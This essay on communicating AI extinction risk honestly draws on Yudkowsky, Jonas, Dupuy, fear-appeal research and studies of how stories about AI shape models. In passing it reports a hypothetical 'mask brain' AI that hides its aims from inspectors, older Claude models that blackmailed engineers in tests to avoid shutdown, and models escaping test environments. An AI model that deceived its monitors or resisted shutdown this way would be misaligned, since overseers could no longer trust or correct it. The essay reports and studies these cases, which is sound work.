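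Yudkowsky defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, to 2 to 1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% also roughly doubles them, so it adds about the same amount of dignity, even though the chance of survival rises by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 17. Someone working against terrible odds can therefore see progress that rounding to the nearest percentage point would hide. Yudkowsky's advice is still to maximise the chance of survival.

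Yudkowsky also warned against self-deception in the post. People who find the truth unbearable tend to assume a lucky break, plan for the world in which it happens, and then assume another. If a plan depends on three independent breaks, each with a 20% chance, it applies to less than 1% of possible futures. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep thinking in terms of the world they believed was real, and to talk plainly about it even if some listeners reacted badly.

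Readers disagreed sharply about the post. One replied that aiming for a dignified death was emotionally the same as giving up. Another said that seeing the post get so many votes felt like going crazy, and could not see how it would help anyone. A third wrote that it had shown them the experts had no plan, and that they would now try to work on alignment themselves. Several approved of the post because they wanted people to share their real estimates. One of them thought Yudkowsky was wrong and put the chance of success at about 30%.

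Some readers couldn't tell what he believed, because he had published the post on April Fools' Day and included an answer that half pretended it was all a joke. A colleague later explained, with his and Soares's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes and that "0%" meant very low, not zero. The title also suggested that all of MIRI had adopted a view that some of its researchers did not share. By Alfour's standard this was poor communication, because the confusion was easy to predict. Although the title sounds fatalistic, the post is only pessimistic, since it asks people to keep trying.

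Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's odds and goal but objected to his slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly finds terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly works out which cards, called outs, could still win the game and plays for the chance of drawing one. Commenters objected that people facing AI, unlike card players, don't know their outs and might do something reckless because they wrongly think it is the last chance.

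Ladish's version would probably be easier for the director to use, and it is no less honest, because he kept the odds the same and changed only how they feel. She can do the same with a narrator who says we are losing and then shows what winning would take.

### How *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends

By 2025 Yudkowsky himself had written a hopeful ending. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, then tells a story in which one does. Its second-to-last chapter, "Shut It Down", calls for an international ban on further steps towards superintelligence, with monitoring of the chips developers would need. In the last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the world avoided the nuclear war many people had expected, and tell officials, journalists and ordinary readers what they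 could do.

This ending is consistent with the title, which is a forecast of what happens if somebody builds the thing. Someone could be almost certain of that forecast and still think that governments might prevent anyone from building it. Readers can't tell from the title how likely governments are to do that. In *A case for courage*, Soares made the modest suggestion that perhaps humanity will decide to do something else, "and maybe we won't all die".

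The book's more hopeful ending may partly reflect new evidence about politics, so it wasn't necessarily added because readers like hope. Soares says he had noticed in private meetings with elected officials in Washington that the message was getting through, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book. The book is also about stopping AI development, whereas the researchers reading the 2022 post were mostly trying to solve alignment before time ran out. A person could expect the alignment work to fail and still have some hope for a halt.

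### Choosing what to say for an audience

People who soften their message often reply that everyone chooses what to say. A doctor explains an operation differently to a child and to a surgeon, and any film leaves out far more than it includes. Zack Davis goes further in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), arguing that whenever people speak, they shape their words for purposes other than informing the listener, for instance by picking truths that make them look good.

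That is a good reason not to treat every omission as a fault. But Davis also thinks that avoiding false sentences isn't enough. If you forbid an AI one bad action without changing its aim, it will look for the nearest action you haven't forbidden. Similarly, a director who wants viewers to feel safe but refuses to lie will look for the nearest true sentence that reassures them.

Whether an omission is dishonest depends partly on the director's reason for it. She may leave out an AI model's trillions of adjustable numbers because viewers would get lost. But if she leaves out her conclusion because viewers would believe it, she is managing their beliefs. She can ask herself whether she would mind a caption explaining the choice. It wouldn't be embarrassing to say that the mathematics was cut to save time, but it would be to say that her forecast was cut because it might have worried viewers.

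Choosing a safer subject can mislead too. In the discussion of his essay, Soares complained that people who fear a reckless race to superintelligence often talk instead about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect listeners to accept this more easily. The danger may be real, and a speaker who cares about it should say so. But listeners will think bioterrorism is the speaker's main worry, and may support measures that target terrorists but do nothing about the race.

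Another participant in that discussion was not convinced that people always have to share their concerns, but agreed that those who do should sound as though they mean it. They could choose a claim they can defend without embarrassment, such as that the threat is real and society should be doing more. This may fully express the view of someone who thinks the risk is 10%. It would also be true coming from the director, but it would leave out most of what she thinks.

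### When the forecast is only an estimate

The director's 60% is her judgement on a question that divides qualified people, not an established fact, so she might say that leaving it out hides nothing viewers were entitled to know. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to Yudkowsky and Soares's case on similar grounds, as the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* suggests. They have a stake in the argument because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

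The uncertainty of a writer's bleak forecast is a good reason for her to say "I think" and to mention that others disagree. But it is a poor reason to end on hope, because the belief that engineers will manage the risk is also an untested estimate. If her forecast is too uncertain to end on, so is the hopeful one, which leaves an uncertain ending.

Being blunt also means giving the estimate she believes after listening to people who disagree with her, which may be less bleak than her first one. Suppose her own reasoning leads her to 80%, but a well-informed colleague whose judgement she trusts as much as her own says 40%. She might then settle on 60% as the figure she would bet on. If she tells viewers 80% because it sounds braver, she overstates her view.

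### Speaking for a coalition

An advocate often speaks for people who agree on a policy but not on the odds. The reader who criticised Leahy and Alfour's use of "lie" gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. This is dishonest only if the campaigner pretends not to want $20. Similarly, someone can honestly support data centre inspections while privately wishing every data centre would close.

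This defence works when the audience knows whether the speaker is giving a personal view. People don't expect a trade union's spokesperson to give a personal view of every clause, but a documentary in which the director narrates her own search for the truth sounds like her own view. The defence also doesn't cover direct lies, such as a campaigner telling a journalist that $15 is enough when he believes it isn't.

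Coalition members may also have honest reasons to avoid the bluntest slogan. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25%, said he couldn't simply say that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" because a badly designed stop could make many futures worse. He compared this to leftists in Iran saying that the Shah's regime should end, which was right in a sense, though a great deal depended on how it ended.

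Another participant thought that many people with this worry gave outsiders the wrong impression. Privately they would stop if they could do it well, but the public heard that stopping is naive. The first participant agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake, and said he was trying to state more consistently that he wished people just wouldn't build it, which took only one more sentence.

### When candour might do harm

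The most serious reply is that the truth can hurt people or move them to do something terrible. "Death with Dignity" distressed some of its readers. *Death and Desperation* raised the fear that the tone of "Death with Dignity" would make vulnerable people feel threatened and without options, and that violence would then start to appeal to them. If a softer ending prevented one attack on a laboratory, a small deception might seem justified.

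Almost nobody in this debate thinks honesty should always take priority. Alfour would lie to a murderer who came to the door asking where a friend was. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI calls candour a good default, which leaves room for exceptions. People in the debate disagree about how much harm would justify deceiving an audience and who gets to judge.

People deciding whether to deceive are badly placed to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, which include lost trust. Leahy and Alfour observe that those who shade their views "to gain influence" are the ones who gain it, while the benefits they promise lie in the future. They think such tactics have more unintended effects than people expect, since potential allies never learn that others share their view. In the discussion of *A dissent on honesty*, one person suggested that people should set their level of truthfulness by its practical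 results. Someone replied that anyone trying to spread the truth about AI risk already has a strong reason to lean towards honesty, because lies distort a community's shared picture of the world.

Deception also takes a decision away from the audience. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* gives the example of robbing a bank, giving a friend the money and saying you won it at poker. The friend may be glad of the cash, but if they would have refused stolen money, you have taken away their chance to do so. Suppose two people watch the director's film. One would respond to a 60% risk by lobbying for a treaty, and the other by working less and spending more time with her children. A falsely hopeful ending may suit the director's plans for both of them, but it prevents them from basing their choices on the facts as the director sees them.

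Withholding a bleak conclusion can help viewers use their own judgement. A teacher may keep her verdict back so that students weigh the evidence instead of copying her, and a director who presents the arguments on both sides and then stops may be doing the same. A blunt conclusion can itself bypass judgement if viewers accept it only because a Nobel laureate said it. Viewers can reach the director's bleak view on their own only if the film includes the strongest evidence for it.

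The murderer at the door has no claim to the truth because he will use it to kill someone, but cinema audiences have done nothing to lose their claim, even if a few members might react badly. A director who fears despair or violence also has honest options. She can keep the odds and change the slogan, as Ladish did, show what people can do, and say plainly that attacking anyone would be wrong and would not help. She would need to consider a lie only if all of these failed, and she would then need much better evidence than a hunch that it would do more good than harm.

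### The writer who put the worst risks in an appendix

A 2022 contest entry shows how hard these cases can be. The Future of Life Institute had asked for plausible, hopeful worlds set in 2045, after the arrival of AI that matches humans at most tasks. One finalist wrote stories in which humanity develops such an AI safely and people live enormously long lives. The writer then posted an appendix on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good with evidence and careful reasoning. It covered some of the grisliest risks, which the writer had noticed but "thought irresponsible to discuss in outward-facing media".

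The stories depend on a method for frightening governments into cooperating. Researchers learn to read an AI's internal beliefs and ask it what would happen if they released it. They might ask whether anything like humans would still exist a century later. If the answer is no, they take it to world leaders as evidence from the AI itself.

In the appendix, the writer describes how this could fail. An AI that expected the inspection might build a "mask brain" that sincerely believes it is friendly, and hide its real aims in a much smaller part of the system that waits until nobody is watching. The readable thoughts would then be reassuring but false. The writer set this worry aside to finish the entry, and admits to not knowing how to prevent it. The writer also says that disaster seems to happen by default unless people prepare.

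The writer did not lie in the stories, since they are fiction and the contest's rules explain why the ending is happy. But the entry accidentally implied that the method could reliably test whether an AI is safe, and the writer got permission to correct this in the entry itself. That was the right place for the correction because readers it might have misled would see it there.

The mask brain, by contrast, appears only in the appendix. Publishing the appendix answers any charge of secrecy, since anyone can read it, and lets experts check the plan against its worst problem. This is much better than telling friends one thing in private and the public another, which Alfour treats as typical of liars. But the forum's readers were the people least likely to need the warning. Someone who came across the stories elsewhere would learn of a hopeful plan, but not that its inventor knew a way it could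 fail and had no remedy.

How bad this is depends on what such a reader believes afterwards. Someone who enjoys the story as a daydream isn't harmed, but someone who concludes that researchers have a workable way to catch a deceptive AI has a false belief that the writer could have foreseen, and an appendix on another website won't correct it. The writer could have fixed most of this without spoiling the happy ending by adding two sentences after the last story: "I don't know how to stop an AI from fooling this test. The appendix explains why that worries me."

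## Whether to show a future worth reaching or one to avoid

The director has decided to state her odds honestly, but she still has to choose what viewers see while they hear them. She could show inspectors walking through a data centre in a world that avoided disaster, or empty cities. Whether the hopeful pictures are wrong for someone who expects disaster depends on what hope is.

### Hoping for something you don't expect

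Philosophers' standard account of hope is that hoping for an outcome means wanting it and thinking it possible. It sets no minimum odds, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) points out.

A director who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% can still hope to avoid it, though she can't honestly be optimistic. On the standard account, even Yudkowsky can hope, since he doesn't think survival is impossible. Some philosophers disagree because they think hope is rational only if the outcome has some minimum probability.

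Many philosophers also think the standard account leaves something out. Ariel Meirav uses the example of Andy and Red, two prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption* who both want to escape and know that it is possible. Andy hopes to escape, but Red despairs and thinks that hoping would threaten his sanity. If hope were only a desire for something and a belief that it is possible, Red would be hoping too.

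Stonestreet's review of *How We Hope* describes Adrienne Martin's example of two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a drug trial with a 1% chance of curing them. They want the cure equally and accept the same odds, but Alan says he joined mainly to help future patients, while Bess says the 1% chance keeps her going. Martin argues that Bess treats the small chance as good enough to plan and daydream on, and her wish for a cure as a reason to do so. Critics reply that this makes hope too deliberate, since someone may hope that an abusive partner will change, yet be ashamed of that hope and unable to stop.

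Like Alan and Bess, two viewers could both accept the director's 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while only one thinks it is enough to act on. Repeating the number won't persuade the other, but seeing how catastrophe could be avoided might. Jack Kwong thinks that people hope only when they can see how the outcome could come about. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, objects that someone in despair about melting ice caps may feel hope as soon as a credible scientist tells them that a solution may exist, before they hear what it is. He concludes that picturing a path is a way to cultivate hope, not part of what hope is. That is enough for the director's purposes, because a conditional ending shows viewers a path.

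Honesty doesn't require her to offer hope either. A review for the John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein told the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates that he wasn't there to give Coates hope. Coates replied, "Good, because I don't want it."

### What makes a hope false

Medical ethicists have thought about this most, because doctors want to keep patients hopeful without deceiving them. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* defines false hope as hope that doesn't rest on a realistic understanding of the chances, and *Where There's Hope, There's Life* argues that causing such hope is wrong. Hope for an unlikely outcome isn't false by this definition if the patient understands the odds. Bess knows that her drug has a 1% chance of working, but a patient who thinks it works half the time has false hope.

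People also use "false hope" for other complaints. *The 'false hope' argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs* found five in debates about giving untested drugs to very ill patients. Critics said the chance of benefit was small, side effects outweighed it, patients lost other opportunities, patients had mistaken beliefs, or patients would struggle to get the drug at all. A hopeful film about an AI treaty could draw the same complaints, since the treaty might be unlikely or have serious drawbacks, it might take effort away from better ideas, or viewers might have no way to help bring it about. The director can answer the complaint about mistaken beliefs by giving her odds, but the others depend on whether the treaty is worth pursuing.

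Even accurate hope can change how much risk people accept. *Where There's Hope, There's Life* explains that patients who start hoping for a recovery often measure other outcomes against it and take greater risks to reach it. If a film ends in a world where AI has cured dementia and abolished poverty, viewers may likewise start to see life without superintelligence as a loss and become more willing to gamble on building it soon. The argument comes from medical ethics and is not a finding about films, but a director who wants people to slow down has reason to worry about it.

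Strong hope can also make people do less. *Hope and Exploitation in Commercial Provision of Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, which is about fertility patients, notes that hope can support determination but can also decline into "wishful passivity".

### The case for a future worth reaching

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence complain that visions of what AI could do for people have shrunk as the technology has come closer. People who expected extinction focused on preventing it, and people in policy avoided anything that sounded like science fiction. The essay describes a world in which AI does paperwork and washing-up, gives everyone a tutor and expert advisers, and speeds up cures for every disease.

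One reason to show a future worth reaching is that people need a shared goal to work together. Two people who both fear an AI takeover may still obstruct each other, because one wants a ban and the other wants their own country to win the race so that nobody worse does. A detailed picture of a working agreement, which AI 2040 tries to provide, gives them something to agree on or argue about.

A movement that offers only prohibition also loses allies. A father whose daughter has an incurable disease may hear "stop building AI" as a decision to let her die. He might support a slowdown if its advocates also wanted a cure and could explain how she would still get one.

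Imagining success also shows people what they have left out of their plans. In the Slowdown ending of AI 2027, alignment is solved but a small committee controls a superintelligence, a problem that doesn't come up in a story that ends in extinction. Rudolf and Florence find a similar gap. Industrial countries needed a large, educated and prosperous middle class to be powerful, which gave governments a reason to look after ordinary people. If AI does most of the mental work, governments may lose that reason. Anyone who wants a good future has to find another way to protect people's interests, and should start before AI takes over that work.

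### How good the evidence for positive visions is

Rudolf and Florence support their picture with data from 142 countries, where life satisfaction correlates at 0.79 with income per person and at 0.74 with energy use per person, both on logarithmic scales. These figures make it plausible that a richer world would be happier, though countries differ in many other ways and the rich ones also use the most energy. The figures are not evidence that describing a rich world leads anyone to work on safety.

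The history in the essay is more direct evidence of what visions do, but it gives reasons both for and against hopeful ones. The AI safety movement grew out of a mailing list on which Yudkowsky and others hoped to set off an intelligence explosion and colonise the universe. Demis Hassabis described DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". Positive visions clearly drew talented people into the field, and many of them went on to build AI as fast as they could. The director would therefore need to show safety work as the way to reach the good future, not as a delay.

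Other advocates of positive stories cite surveys and psychology. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Advocates think too few people are excited and that hopeful stories could change that. But worried people may already support safety rules, and making them more excited could weaken that support.

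Advocates of hopeful endings also cite a 2012 review of health studies, which found that messages about the benefits of acting encouraged habits such as exercise and giving up smoking more effectively than messages about the harms of not acting. "Quit now and you'll breathe more easily" tells smokers what to do and what benefit they will feel. A description of a gleaming city in 2045 tells readers neither, so the finding supports a conditional ending more than a utopian one. Advocates of warnings can cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on loss aversion, which found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. But this is weak evidence about how people respond to the risk of extinction, because the experiments used small imaginary gambles with known odds.

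### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The best-known philosophical argument for describing disaster is in Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 with nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in mind. His rule is that when people can't tell which forecast is right, they should give more heed to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility* explains that he thought possible irreparable harm should outweigh speculative promises, and that he was not recommending panic.

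Jonas gave three main reasons. An unprecedented venture can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. Evolution moves in tiny steps, so its individual mistakes are survivable, but technology moves in large steps and leaves little time to correct mistakes. Technologies also gather momentum, so people have the most freedom to change course at the beginning and should be most careful then.

Jonas's third reason is that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on an improvement, however splendid, because humanity could manage without it. He accepted that people may gamble with their own property and sometimes have to gamble with other people's. He also allowed that a leader might risk everything to escape an even greater evil.

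Jonas also thought that people learn what they value through fear. Viewers may not realise how much they care about choosing their own government until they see a world in which machines make every decision. Distant disasters don't frighten people on their own, so he thought we have a duty to imagine them and let ourselves be frightened. This is a good argument for showing people a future to avoid.

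The usual objection to Jonas's rule is that there is a prophecy of doom for almost any choice. If the world stops developing AI, a pandemic that AI could have prevented might kill a billion people. If democracies stop, a dictatorship might build superintelligence first. Jonas's defenders can answer that humanity could recover from a pandemic but not from extinction. That answer works for some comparisons, but a worldwide dictatorship might be just as irreversible. Choosing between two irreversible disasters requires estimating how likely each one is, and Jonas meant his rule for cases in which nobody could do that well.

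The rule also needs a test of credibility, since otherwise anyone could block anything by inventing a way it could end the world. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Soares about whether an AI takeover passes that test.

Others object to Jonas's politics and call him an authoritarian, because he suggested that halting an ecological crisis might require tyranny and a noble lie. A more sympathetic reading is that he wrote those passages to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still could. Either way, a director who thinks deception is wrong can accept his rule about forecasts and reject the noble lie.

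She can follow Jonas's rule and still film the treaty. The rule is about which forecast should guide a decision, and a society that takes the prophecy of doom seriously also needs to know what to do instead.

### Dupuy and a disaster treated as fate

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who built on Jonas, thought people already know enough about the catastrophes ahead but don't believe what they know. A disaster feels unreal while it is one possibility among many, and seems inevitable only after it has happened. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), Dupuy proposed an "enlightened doomsaying" in which people treat the catastrophe as fixed in the future, imagine looking back from it, and are horrified enough to prevent it.

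He liked to retell a story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that everybody ignores, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes out into the street. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that they are the dead, and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build the ark, so that what Noah said will turn out to be false.

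Dupuy saw that a forecast can become false because people hear it. If Noah announces a flood that will kill everyone and people respond by building enough arks, his forecast was wrong. If he announces that all will be well, nobody builds anything and he is wrong again. Dupuy's solution was to leave room for an accident. The catastrophe remains humanity's fate, and people keep putting it off but can never be sure they will succeed. He thought nuclear deterrence worked like this, because near misses reminded leaders of the catastrophe they faced.

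A forecast given as a percentage can stay accurate even when people act on it. Suppose the risk is 60% if nobody worries, and people's precautions lower it by 6 points for every 10 points of risk that a trusted forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 60%, the risk falls to 24%, and the forecast was too high. If the forecaster announces 37.5%, the risk falls by 22.5 points to 37.5%, and the forecast is right. One film will hardly change the risk, so the director can give her own estimate without adjusting for the film's effect.

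The main objection to Dupuy is that his method seems to need people to believe two incompatible things, that the disaster is certain and that they can prevent it. Someone who really thought the flood was certain to kill everyone would have no reason to build an ark, and the carpenter helps only because he doesn't take Noah literally. Another objection is that a director who calls the disaster unavoidable while thinking that people can avoid it is lying.

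Noah isn't lying, because everyone can see that his mourning for tomorrow's dead is a performance. A film could do the same by opening with a survivor in 2045 who explains how people lost control, then returning to the present, where there is still time to prevent this. The film as a whole would be pessimistic, but the opening would be fatalistic on its own, and somebody might post only that part online.

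### Warnings that succeed by proving false

If a warning works, the disaster doesn't happen and the person who gave it looks foolish. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas saying it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly.

The public can't easily tell a warning that worked from one that was always wrong. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new date, and very little broke. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster, partly because some countries that did much less also had few problems. The ozone layer is a clearer case. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists then measured the chemicals declining and the ozone beginning to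 recover.

A communicator can prepare for this by giving a conditional warning. "If companies build superintelligence with today's methods, we will probably lose control of it" does not become false when governments stop them. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same form. But if governments do stop them, the claim goes untested, and critics such as Barnett and colleagues already call such stories unfalsifiable. It helps to add predictions that people can check sooner, such as that more models will break out of their test environments over the next year.

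### Warnings that help to cause the disaster

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Rudolf and Florence give the example of Oedipus, whose father heard a prophecy that his son would kill him and ordered the baby's death. Oedipus survived, grew up without knowing his father, and killed him years later when they met on the road. The father's mistake was how he responded to the prophecy, since he could have heard the same news and raised the boy kindly. The story is a reason to consider how an audience will respond to a warning, but it doesn't show that warnings themselves are harmful.

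One harmful response to a pessimistic forecast is to race. Suppose each of two countries values both slowing down at 10, racing at 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. If a country thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will slow down, slowing down is worth 10 × *q* to it, so it should slow down only if *q* is above 60%. A widely believed forecast that "the other side will never stop" could lower *q* from 70% to 50% and start a race that neither country wanted. Raising *q* could prevent a race, and this may be the best argument for showing a treaty that works.

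The argument depends on those invented values. If a country would rather race even when it is sure the other has slowed down, perhaps because it hopes to dominate the world, hopeful expectations won't help until inspections and penalties make racing less attractive. People who disagree about hopeful films may really be disagreeing about which of these situations the United States and China are in.

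Resignation works in a similar way. Many people would join a campaign only if they expected others to join, so telling them that nobody will act gives each a reason to stay at home. The director can avoid this without changing her forecast. "Governments won't sign unless many more people demand it" is as gloomy about the present as "governments will never sign", but it makes clear to viewers that the outcome depends partly on what they do.

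Warnings can also attract people to the technology. Rudolf and Florence mention that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got him interested in AI. This is only an anecdote, and nobody knows what Altman would have done otherwise. It is also poor evidence against gloomy endings, because Yudkowsky's early writing was very enthusiastic about superintelligence.

### What stories about AI do to AI models

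AI models learn from human writing, so a model might learn to behave like a murderous AI in a story. During pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then turn it into a helpful assistant during post-training. Some add a stage in between, called midtraining, using documents they have chosen. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model behaves badly because its training text describes AIs behaving badly.

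Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small models, each on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI and many depictions of evil fictional machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, including news stories, research papers and film plots, in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

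The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They based one scenario on the passage in AI 2027 where Agent-4 designs its successor. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| What the model read | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
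| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The lower figures for the filtered model suggest that what people have already written about AI makes models somewhat worse. Adding more bad examples made little difference, and none on scenarios the documents didn't cover. Adding good examples made a large difference, much of which remained after post-training. However, the model whose training included text about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues point out that their models were far behind the best ones and that choosing between two written options is a simple test.

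In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in reasoning, but not in safety. The expected difference appeared on the original multiple-choice questions, though it was smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the researchers found no significant difference between the three on average. They suggest that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

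Anthropic has found larger benefits. Its older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations they had most likely picked up from science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that the new stories helped, but weaker evidence that science fiction had caused the blackmail, because testing that would require a model trained without it.

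Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude without any stories, using conversations in which it gave people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced bad behaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

Later training can also override what a model read earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for trading ships. One model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules instead of maximising profit. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples with ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still spoke of the charter just as approvingly.

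A few stories can noticeably change a model's behavior if they come late in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained the finished model GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories about people helping one another. In 100 of the stories, somebody insulted the helper, who stayed friendly but began to give subtly harmful advice. The model then did the same in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user was polite. None of the characters was an AI. In further experiments, models copied characters who resembled them, such as helpful ones, more than they copied dismissive ones.

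### Whether this should change the film's ending

These experiments give the director very little reason to change her ending. A ninety-minute documentary might contain 16,000 tokens of speech. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AIs, or roughly 340,000 films' worth. This raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points. If people wrote 10,000 web pages about the film, at 1,000 tokens each, that would be less than 0.2% of what the researchers added, and AI companies train on far more text than the researchers did. The 100 stories in *Story Imprinting* had a larger effect because they made up 1.7% of the model's final training, and developers choose what goes into that stage.

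The experiments also varied how the characters behaved, not whether humanity survived. The Slowdown ending of AI 2027 is hopeful, but it still shows an AI that lies to its makers. A director who tells the camera that the odds are bad hasn't shown a model any AI behaviour to copy. If she wants to help anyway, she could include a scene in which an AI could deceive its developers but chooses not to, as in many of Tice and colleagues' most useful documents. A developer who is still worried about the film can leave it out of the training data.

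## What climate research says about fear, hope and endings

The director can ignore her film's effect on AI models, but she is making it to affect people. She wants viewers to worry about AI as much as she thinks the danger deserves, and then to do something about it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether frightening messages achieve this, mostly in health campaigns. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on climate change, and a few of those experiments varied only the message's ending.

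### How fear leads to action or avoidance

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Early theorists thought that fear motivates people up to a point and then makes them turn away, so a moderately frightening message would work best. The evidence didn't support this idea, and researchers dropped it in the 1970s. In 1970 Howard Leventhal suggested that frightened people may try to deal with the danger or with their own fear, but he couldn't say what determines which they do. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, offered an answer in 1992 with her extended parallel process model, which Allen and Witte (2004) explain in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*.

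A person first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they stop there and ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become frightened, and the fear pushes them to consider whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. If either answer is no, they see no point in trying to control the danger, so they try to control their fear instead. Someone who sees a warning about skin cancer might deny being at risk, refuse to think about it, or decide that the warning is manipulative. When a message doesn't mention a response, people judge efficacy from past experience and existing beliefs.

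If the model is right, each of the four endings has a different problem. A reassuring ending makes the threat seem smaller, so viewers may never reach the second judgement. A fatalistic ending frightens viewers and shows that nothing would work, which should produce the most denial. The effect of a pessimistic ending depends on whether viewers can think of a response. Few of them have influenced AI policy, so they may hear "we could still decide not to build them" and assume that "we" means somebody else. A conditional ending gives viewers a response, but if the film shows it succeeding easily, the threat may seem smaller too.

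### Whether frightening messages backfire

Witte and Mike Allen tested the model against more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Researchers often express these results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. At a *d* of 0.3, a random person from the frightened group has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other group.

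Stronger fear appeals correlated with attitudes (*r* = 0.14, *d* ≈ 0.28), intentions (*r* = 0.11, *d* ≈ 0.22) and behaviour (*r* = 0.15, *d* ≈ 0.30). They also increased defensive reactions such as denial (*r* = 0.20, *d* ≈ 0.41). Fear therefore produced both responses the model describes, and people who reacted more defensively tended to change less.

The model also predicts that threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects, so extra fear persuades much more when efficacy is high. Witte and Allen found no significant evidence of this. When efficacy was low, high-threat messages were still somewhat more persuasive than low-threat ones. Witte and Allen advise health campaigners that strong fear works only alongside equally strong efficacy, which goes further than this result supports. But they point out that the test included few studies, so it could have missed a real pattern.

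*Appealing to Fear*, a larger meta-analysis published in 2015 by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages that assured people they could do something useful had an effect of 0.43. Messages without that assurance still worked, but about half as well, with an effect of 0.21. The researchers looked for any condition in which fear appeals did harm on average and found none.

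Single studies sometimes had different results. In the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, one experiment on a message about bulimia found an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high. Each figure is based on 22 people, so the negative one could easily be due to chance. An anti-smoking experiment with more than 270 people for each figure found an effect of −0.01 when efficacy was low, meaning the frightening message neither helped nor harmed, and 0.81 when it was high.

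Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a similar conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour rather than stated intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. This supports Witte's model better than her own meta-analysis did, but six studies is a small base, and finding no effect at low efficacy does not show that threat backfires.

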